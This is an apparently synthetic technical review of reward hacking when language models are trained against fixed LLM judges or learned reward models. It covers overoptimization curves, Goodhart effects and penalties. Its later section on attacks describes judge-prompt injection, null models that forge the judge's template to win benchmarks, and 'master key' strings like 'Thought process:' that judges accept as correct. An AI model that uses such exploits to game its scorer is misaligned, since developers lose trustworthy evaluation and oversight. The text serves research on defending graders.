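# Training against a fixed language-model judge: how it is exploited, and how it compares with a learned reward model

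## What a fixed judge is, and what counts as exploiting it

A language model gets much of its final behaviour from reinforcement learning. It writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A few lines of code can score answers to mathematics problems with known results, or programs that come with tests. But an essay or a research report has no answer key, and people are too slow to grade the tens of thousands of answers that even a small training run produces. Developers therefore often use a second language model, the judge, to read and score each answer. The judge's weights usually stay fixed while the model in training, the policy, adapts to it over hundreds of steps. The policy can therefore learn to exploit any regular mistake the judge makes. Developers need to know whether a general-purpose language model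 is harder or easier to exploit in this role than a model trained specifically for scoring.

Developers already commonly train models on a language model's judgments. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 model, counts mathematics and competition programming as verifiable and a research report as usually not, and has the model evaluate its own output where no check exists. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) list creative writing, instruction following, healthcare and scientific assistance among the fields where developers train on a judge's scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, Brown-Cohen and Kenton wrote that they expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. (RLAIF,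 reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) They reason that nearly every task has some part that no program can check, such as whether code that passes its tests is also maintainable, and that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could grade quickly.

The same post contains the hypothesis that strong optimization against any fixed provider of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. The evidence comes from competition mathematics, so the general claim is a conjecture. If it is right, no fixed scorer is safe, and scorers can differ only in how soon and how badly they fail.

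### The training loop

In each training step, the algorithm draws a new batch of prompts, and the policy samples several answers to each. Software puts each prompt and answer into a fixed grading template and passes it to the judge. The judge returns a verdict, which the software turns into a number. The algorithm then uses these numbers to adjust the policy's weights. In the small-model experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), each step used 32 prompts with eight answers each, and a run lasted 300 steps. The judge therefore grades 76,800 answers per run, and each is a chance for the policy to produce something the judge wrongly accepts.

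A judge's verdict can be turned into a numerical reward in several ways. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post, sampled the judge eight times per answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave 0.75. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked the judge for a grade from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

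Most of these experiments use the same update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r₈, the advantage of answer i is

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

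and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the judge gives 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and accepts one answer out of eight. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +2.47 and each of the others −0.35. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer gets only +0.54, and the two rejected ones get −1.62. If it accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

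This calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted answer was right, so a wrong answer gets the same +2.47 as a correct one if the judge accepts it and rejects the other seven.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard version of GRPO also penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Lyu and colleagues trained without this penalty. Liu and colleagues also trained without it, and report that adding it did not prevent exploitation in their runs.

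Optimization can also exploit a judge's errors without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers, the judge scores them all, and only the top-scoring one is kept. As n grows, the winning answer is more likely to have won because of a scoring error. In prompt optimization, a program repeatedly rewrites the model's prompt and keeps the versions that score better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that ended up stuffing the prompt with words its judge weighted heavily.

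### Three kinds of scorer

An off-the-shelf judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade. The prompt can be very short. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gave the judge a problem and a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, yes or no. Nobody had trained the paper's judges for grading, and changing the criteria takes only an edit to the prompt.

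A trained judge also writes its verdict as text, but it has been fine-tuned on examples of grading. Liu and colleagues built theirs from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using about 164,000 examples graded by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. Some of these judges reason at length before giving a grade, while others give it immediately.

A scalar reward model outputs a single number and no text. In the usual design, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, a pretrained language model processes the prompt and answer together, and a linear projection maps the final layer's representation to that number. The model is typically trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer labeled, to score the preferred answer higher than the other. "Learned reward model" covers both trained judges and scalar reward models, since both have learned to score from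 data.

Some language-model judges are close to being scalar reward models. If a fine-tuned judge outputs one digit without reasoning, and the reward is the average of the possible digits weighted by their probabilities, the judge differs from a scalar reward model almost only in its output layer.

The literature uses "judge" and "reward model" loosely, which makes results easy to misread. Liu and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "LLM-judge" for reward models as well. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calls judges "generative reward models", although its grader is gpt-oss-120b working from a prompt, which makes it an off-the-shelf judge. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) prompts general-purpose models and trains no scorer, despite its title. Surveys such as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*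 (2026) sort scorers by architecture, into "discriminative" ones that output a number and "generative" ones that output text or token probabilities. That split groups off-the-shelf judges with trained ones, so it hides the difference that matters here.

The three kinds of scorer get similar results on ordinary accuracy tests. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with known preferences. Averaged over both, the best off-the-shelf judge, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, reached 79.6%, the best scalar reward model 79.1%, and the paper's own trained judge 81.1%. But these tests use fixed answer pairs, while a policy in training moves towards whatever the scorer overrates. A scorer that makes few errors on a fixed test may still have one that the policy can learn to exploit.

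### With or without a reference, alone or in pairs

A reference-based judge sees a correct answer alongside the policy's answer and decides whether the two agree. This is useful when a correct result can take many forms and a simple rule would miss some of them. Lyu and colleagues studied this kind of judge. Wang's experiments use reference-free judges, which see only the question and the policy's answer. Wang writes that such a judge "scores plausibility, not correctness". *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites Krumdick and colleagues, who found that judges without a reference struggle to assess correctness on questions they cannot answer themselves.

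The reference-based judges in Lyu and colleagues' study accept some strings that contain no answer, such as a lone opening brace, while Wang's reference-free judges mostly err by accepting fluent solutions that contain a mistake. Because the weaknesses differ, a low error rate in one setting is poor evidence about the other. Open-ended tasks rarely have a single correct answer to give the judge, so judges for these tasks often use a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one.

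A judge can also score answers singly or compare them in pairs. Liu and colleagues compared pairs, rewarding each answer by the share of other answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the number grows with the square of the group size. On the same hardware, their training took roughly six times as long as with single scores. Kenton and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, the policy exploited a pairwise judge faster than a judge of single solutions, even though ranking two answers seems easier than grading one. This happened because the pairwise judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

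### Reward hacking, noise and honest improvement

Wang, Hao and colleagues give a definition that keeps the relevant quantities apart. They write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

The true reward is the quality the developers want. The bias is whatever the judge systematically adds to the score for features such as length, flattery or self-praise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises during training while the average true reward stays flat or falls.

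Random errors (noise) are much less harmful than consistent ones (bias). A judge that occasionally accepts wrong answers at random slows learning, but the policy can't learn to exploit these errors because no style of answer reliably triggers them. Averaging several votes from the same judge, as Kenton and colleagues do, reduces the noise but not the bias. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* tested which reward errors generalise and found that only structured errors did, which in that experiment meant good answers rejected in a consistent pattern.

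The judge's score rises both when the policy honestly improves and when it hacks the judge. Telling the two apart takes a second, better measure that plays no part in training, called the gold reward. Much of the research uses mathematics for this reason, since the answer key can be kept out of training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) compared the two measures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and reference-free judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge passed rose by 0.16 to 0.21, while the share that matched the answer key did not change detectably. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. The other two runs showed no sign of hacking.

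A judge makes some errors before training starts, and those are not hacking, so Lyu and colleagues count only the rise in errors from step 0. In real runs, the policy often gets better at the task and at exploiting the judge at the same time. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was already accepting markedly more wrong answers before the policy's accuracy in training peaked. Under the strict definition, that early period is not yet hacking, although exploitation has clearly begun.

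### What "harder to exploit" can mean

The initial false-positive rate is the measure that takes the least compute, because it needs no training run. It is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before the policy has adapted to it. Across Wang's pairings of policy and judge, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.56.

The onset of exploitation is the step at which it passes some threshold. Wang defines a "fooled fraction",

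h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ the one at the start. It is 0 before training and 1 once the judge accepts every wrong answer. Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two measurements in a row. The choice of judge is only part of what sets the date. Wang, Hao and colleagues held the judge model fixed and added one artificial bias at a time, and onset came anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the bias and the task.

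Depth is the fraction of cases in which the judge is fooled, once that fraction levels off. A judge can be exploited early in training and its error rate can still level off at a modest value, so depth needs to be measured separately.

Developers care most about how good the policy is, at its peak and at the end of training. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy trained against the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop. The policy's quality at the end of training is therefore the more realistic measure for tasks that need a judge.

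Finally, an exploit may work on one judge or on many. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the strategy it found also worked on gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard, and on GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard. An exploit that works on other judges is especially harmful because checking the results with an independent judge doesn't reveal it.

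These measures can rank the same judges differently. The table gives Wang's averages for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which started at 33% accuracy on held-out problems.

| Judge | False-positive rate at start | Steps until h = 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.161 | over 150 in three of four runs | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.265 | 26 | 0.82 | 25% |
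| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.282 | 44 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.449 | 19 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 39 | 0.83 | 11% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B accept the same share of wrong answers before training, but exploitation takes twice as long to begin with the Llama judge. Compared with Qwen2.5-3B, the Llama judge is worse before training, is exploited later but to the same depth, and leaves the trained model much less accurate. Each judge had only two to four runs, so small gaps mean little, and some of the ordering depends on the threshold. At h = 0.3, exploitation begins only about one step later with the Llama judge than with Qwen2.5-3B.

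A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can still be exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues compared a small verifier, fine-tuned for checking answers, with the model it came from. The verifier was more accurate, at 0.979 against 0.933. But on hard problems, with the same starting policies, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one.

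## How proxy reward and true quality come apart

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from scalar reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked proxy and gold reward as a policy moved away from its starting point. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, along a curve regular enough to fit with a two-constant formula. Most later work starts from that formula, although it describes a scorer trained on preference data rather than a fixed language-model judge.

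### A reward model that plays the human

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much because each point on such a curve needs many labels and the differences between points are small. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each one and scored the results with the gold model. This design provides as many labels as needed, but it leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

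One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

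Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and could be optimized against for longer before those scores fell. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many was much better. Gao and colleagues also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters. It started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but both policies' scores peaked at almost the same distance from the start. They compared only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

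### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measure distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, the fitted forms are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants *a* and *b* are positive and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* is the gain per unit of distance early on, and *b* is how quickly that gain shrinks. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fit the results for reward models of every size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew.

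The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d.

Best-of-n selection has a known KL divergence, so its curve can be drawn without training anything. Rank all the answers the policy could give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in that ranking, from 0 to 1. A random answer has a uniformly distributed u, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. The average of log u among them is −1/n, so

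KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a = 1 and b = 0.25 (made-up values chosen for easy arithmetic), the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples give most of the benefit, and the decline after the peak is slow. For reinforcement learning, with a = 1 and b = 0.5 (also invented values), the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = e ≈ 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and falls to zero at about 55 nats. If b were 0.4 instead, the peak would move to 20 nats. The stopping point depends exponentially on the ratio of the two constants, so a small error in estimating them can make it far too early or too late.

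Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. A distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward.

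The second formula also predicts the effect of replacing the scorer. If developers train a new reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, and the constants stay the same each time, the final gold reward is b·d·log k higher than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the intervals become very short.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

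Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the effect into four types.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, only one point above average on the gold reward. Selecting more strongly on the proxy still never lowers the gold reward on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward starts to fall.

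Extremal Goodhart happens when the policy leaves the range in which the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may always be better in a reward model's training data. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline after the peak. They found that b falls as reward models get larger, which they interpret as growing robustness to this effect.

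Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its reward by padding its answers without adding information.

In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, for example by working out how its judge reads answers and planting text to mislead it. Gao and colleagues assumed that their GPT-3 policies were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted curves might break down with more capable models. Today's policies are far more capable, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the constants they fitted in 2022.

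### How much distance preference data buys

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference pairs. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. As the gold measure of quality, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. Quality again rose and then fell with distance, often within the first pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

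Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Now suppose the reward model learned from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p are relevant to any given prompt, so the data can single out the best of at most about 2pM candidates. A policy that moves K nats from its starting point can do roughly what picking the best of e^K answers does. The smaller of the two limits applies:

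gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Increasing the distance beyond about log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit. The useful distance grows very slowly with data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a hundredfold increase adds 4.6 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M by repeating Gao's design with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The first two fits are hardly distinguishable for that proxy, but the square root had a clearer advantage with larger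 proxies. The trend also held when a third of the labels were randomly flipped, though the fit was somewhat looser.

The work by Aouad and colleagues has two limitations. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool rather than training a policy, and their theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models fall short of that estimate, and this shortfall causes the decline in gold reward.

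### An off-the-shelf judge has no M

An off-the-shelf judge has not been trained on comparisons of the policy's answers, so there is no M to put into the formula. Its knowledge comes from pretraining and the later training that made it a useful assistant. One could define an effective M as the number of comparisons needed to train an equally good reward model, but one would have to measure it separately for every task and grading prompt.

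The other half of the bound does carry over. No scorer of any kind can raise the gold reward by more than σ√(2K) within K nats, if gold rewards are roughly normal. Near the starting point, one can also say how much of this maximum a given judge delivers. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for small K, when a policy shifts smoothly towards higher-scoring answers,

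gain ≈ A√K + B·K

where A equals √2 times σ times the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold ratings. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 thus gets half the maximum at first. B is a correction for how good the highest-scoring answers really are, and when it is negative the gains tail off. With d for √K, the expression becomes d(A + B·d), the same shape as Gao's best-of-n formula.

Choi and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the judge and human ratings of summaries as the measure of true quality. They estimated A and B on 30% of the summaries and predicted the effect of favouring high-scoring summaries among the rest. At 0.10 nats, the actual gain averaged 0.068 points and the prediction was off by 0.012. The formula also worked with Qwen2.5-32B, another off-the-shelf judge, and with a scalar reward model. But 0.10 nats is a tiny distance, about half the 0.19 nats from choosing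 the better of two answers. The formula is an expansion around the starting point and would hold near it for almost any scorer, so its success does not show where a judge's curve peaks.

No fitted law yet describes how gold reward rises and falls as a policy trains against an off-the-shelf judge. For trained judges, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) fits policy quality to model size, but it does not identify how far a policy can safely move from its starting point. A developer with a scalar reward model can run Gao's experiment on a similar model, and knows that training the reward model on more comparisons will let the policy move further before gold reward peaks. A developer with an off-the-shelf judge has no published constants to start from and no training data to increase.

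It is also doubtful that the 2022 curve transfers simply to such judges, partly because they give coarse scores. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n assumes that no two answers tie. If a judge says only yes or no, and accepts half of the policy's answers to a prompt, best-of-n can't move the policy further than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n is, because it can only choose at random among the accepted answers. Averaging votes or weighting grades by their probabilities removes many of the ties, which allows stronger optimization of both the judge's errors and its good judgments.

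Scalar reward models and off-the-shelf judges also differ in where their errors lie. Developers usually train a scalar reward model on answers from the initial policy, so as the policy moves away from its starting point, its answers also move away from the reward model's training data. That is why distance from the initial policy predicts error so well in Gao's experiments. An off-the-shelf judge isn't trained around that policy's answers, so it may be reliable on answers far from them and wrong about some that the initial policy often gives.

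*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies in a small calculation, where a policy chooses among five outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. Optimizing against it raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40, which is Gao's hump. The second proxy overrates an output that is already common. Even a restricted optimizer, one that can't reach every distribution over the outputs, then lowers the true reward to 0.04 while raising the proxy reward to 0.87. Off-the-shelf judges probably have many errors of the second kind, since Wang's judges already accepted many wrong answers before any training.

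### Penalizing distance, penalizing steepness

If quality falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, the obvious remedy is to penalize that distance. A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so the policy moves further only where the judge's score rises by more than the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but the same gold reward. The penalty just made them stop earlier. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

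*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a bad proxy but still leaves the policy maximizing it. Stopping early helps if the proxy's errors lie far from the starting policy, but if they lie close to it, the policy will reach them under any KL limit loose enough to let it learn. Such nearby errors may be one reason the KL penalty failed in Liu and colleagues' runs at every weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1.

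Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalised the steepness of the reward instead of how far the policy moves from its starting point. Among other tests, they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-1.5B judge. The judge was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's full response, and it returned a score from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, because the policy had learned to get high scores by writing long strings of brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives final accuracy on test problems, alongside results from runs in which a simple program checked the answers.

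| Policy size and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, program | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5B, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, program | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5B, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy started at 37.5%, so training against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability to answer correctly. A KL penalty prevented that. For the smaller policy, the KL penalty kept the judge's scores from rising uncontrollably, but accuracy was only 3.5 points higher than with no penalty, which is within the variation between the three runs. Gradient regularization worked better for both policies. Even with it, training against the judge left the smaller policy 15 points less accurate than training against the program, and the larger one 8 points less accurate.

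The method subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The software estimates the effect of this term by computing the gradient, moving the weights slightly along it, computing the gradient again on the same answers, and using the difference between the two gradients. In one of the paper's set-ups, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes over seven seconds.

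A small gradient penalty should limit reward hacking because it steers training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. At a flat maximum, small changes to an answer also barely change its score. If the true reward differs little between two similar answers, a judge that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one, so the policy avoids errors of this kind by avoiding steep regions. Consistent with this argument, the gradient in the unpenalized runs grew just as the hacking began. Gradient growth could therefore serve as a warning sign that doesn't require an answer key.

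Gradient regularization also helped when policies were trained against learned reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained against a scalar reward model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when gradient regularization was used, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither.

The proof behind the argument assumes that answers vary continuously, which text doesn't. It also assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, but in mathematics one wrong digit can spoil an otherwise identical solution. A more practical worry is that a judge can be wrong across a wide range of answers whose scores barely differ. Stray brackets and tags look like a steep error, since removing them changes the score but not the meaning. By contrast, a reference-free judge that accepts fluent solutions containing a mistake may well give similar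 scores to thousands of them, and a penalty on steepness then wouldn't push the policy away from them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even encourage hacking in such a case. They did not see this happen, but their GSM8K judge was given the correct answer.

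## Adversarial attacks on judges and on reward models

An overoptimization curve shows how much harm a scorer's errors do as a policy moves towards them. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for the errors directly by building an input meant to get an undeserved high score, often one that contains no answer, and counting how often the scorer accepts it. This is quick because no policy has to be in training. However, the harm in training also depends on how often a policy would write such an input, which the attack doesn't measure.

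Attackers differ in how much access they have to the scorer. An attacker with the scorer's weights can calculate how each change to a string would shift the score. An attacker with only the scores has to try many strings and keep the ones that score highest. An attacker with neither can still reuse strings that fooled other models. A policy in training learns from scores alone, but it gets tens of thousands of them in a single run.

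The inputs also work in different ways. Some are empty or generic, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Some address the judge as if they were part of its instructions. Others come from an automated search and may look like random words. Many attacks combine these methods, for example by starting with a forged instruction and refining it through search.

### The first attacks on judges

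Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's score for any text they were added to. They built each phrase one word at a time, choosing the word that most raised the average score given by FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. Four words raised the average overall score of summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and that of dialogue replies from 2.93 to 4.63. They then tried the same phrases on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 without further search. The phrases raised the scores that nearly all of these judges gave to dialogue replies, but results on summaries were mixed.

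Pairwise judging was much more robust. When FlanT5-xl compared two texts, adding a four-word phrase to one of them raised that text's average chance of winning from 50% to at most 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the phrase has to work against every text the judge might compare it with. But Kenton and colleagues found that, in training, the policy exploited a pairwise judge faster. The two results are compatible because a policy can tailor each answer to its prompt instead of relying on one universal phrase.

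A pairwise judge is also far less safe from an attacker who has its weights. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presented JudgeDeceiver, which inserts a sequence into one candidate answer so that the judge picks that answer whatever the others are. The method uses gradients to optimize the sequence for an objective that Shi and colleagues describe as having three parts: it makes a verdict for the attacker's answer more likely, puts extra weight on the token that identifies that answer, and keeps the sequence from looking too unnatural. The attack had high success rates against two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, and did much better than handwritten injections. It also worked in a case study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. But the attacker optimizes each sequence for one chosen question, so JudgeDeceiver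 is narrower than an attack phrase that works on any text.

Both papers tested defences based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity separated Raina's attacked texts from clean ones fairly well, but it was insufficient against JudgeDeceiver, which optimizes for low perplexity.

The most striking early result did not require access to the judge's weights. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that return the same text for every instruction, to benchmarks in which GPT-4 is the judge. When that text contained only self-praise or instructions to the judge about which verdict to give, the null models won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions.

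A null model, which gives the same answer to every prompt, used an answer that imitated the formatting of the judge's own prompt. The real comparison seemed to end and a new one, between two blank answers, seemed to begin. GPT-4, acting as the judge, then evaluated the fake comparison. It tended to choose the first of two identical answers, and the forged layout made that choice count as a win for the null model. The null model won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for answer length. Adding a prefix found by random search raised its scores further, above the best verified scores on all three benchmarks.

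| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues developed the prefix on a public set of instructions, without using the benchmarks' instructions. Against Llama-3 judges, the forged template alone won only 2.9% of comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that these models are harder to mislead this way because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. Random search raised both figures to about 95%. A prefix developed on paraphrased versions of the grading prompt still won 92.1% of comparisons against Llama-3-8B with the official prompt, so keeping the exact prompt secret gives little protection.

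Persuasive language can raise a judge's score when it accompanies a solution. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added such language to incorrect mathematics solutions and found that judges scored them up to 8% higher on average. Larger judges were not much more resistant. A null model's output contains no solution for the judge to overrate, which may explain why self-praise alone did so badly on AlpacaEval.

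### One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge

The attacks above were deliberate, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw by accident when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with an off-the-shelf judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply despite a small KL penalty. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" and nothing else to 94% of them, and most of its other replies were variations on "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

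They then tested how common the flaw was, using ten strings that they call "master keys". Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six are openings without any content: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each string served as the complete answer to every question in five test sets, so any acceptance was a false positive. Three of the sets covered mathematics (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and past problems from AIME, an American competition), and two covered general knowledge and reasoning (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning).

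| Judge | Type | Average false-positive rate | Worst string and test set |
|---|---|---|---|
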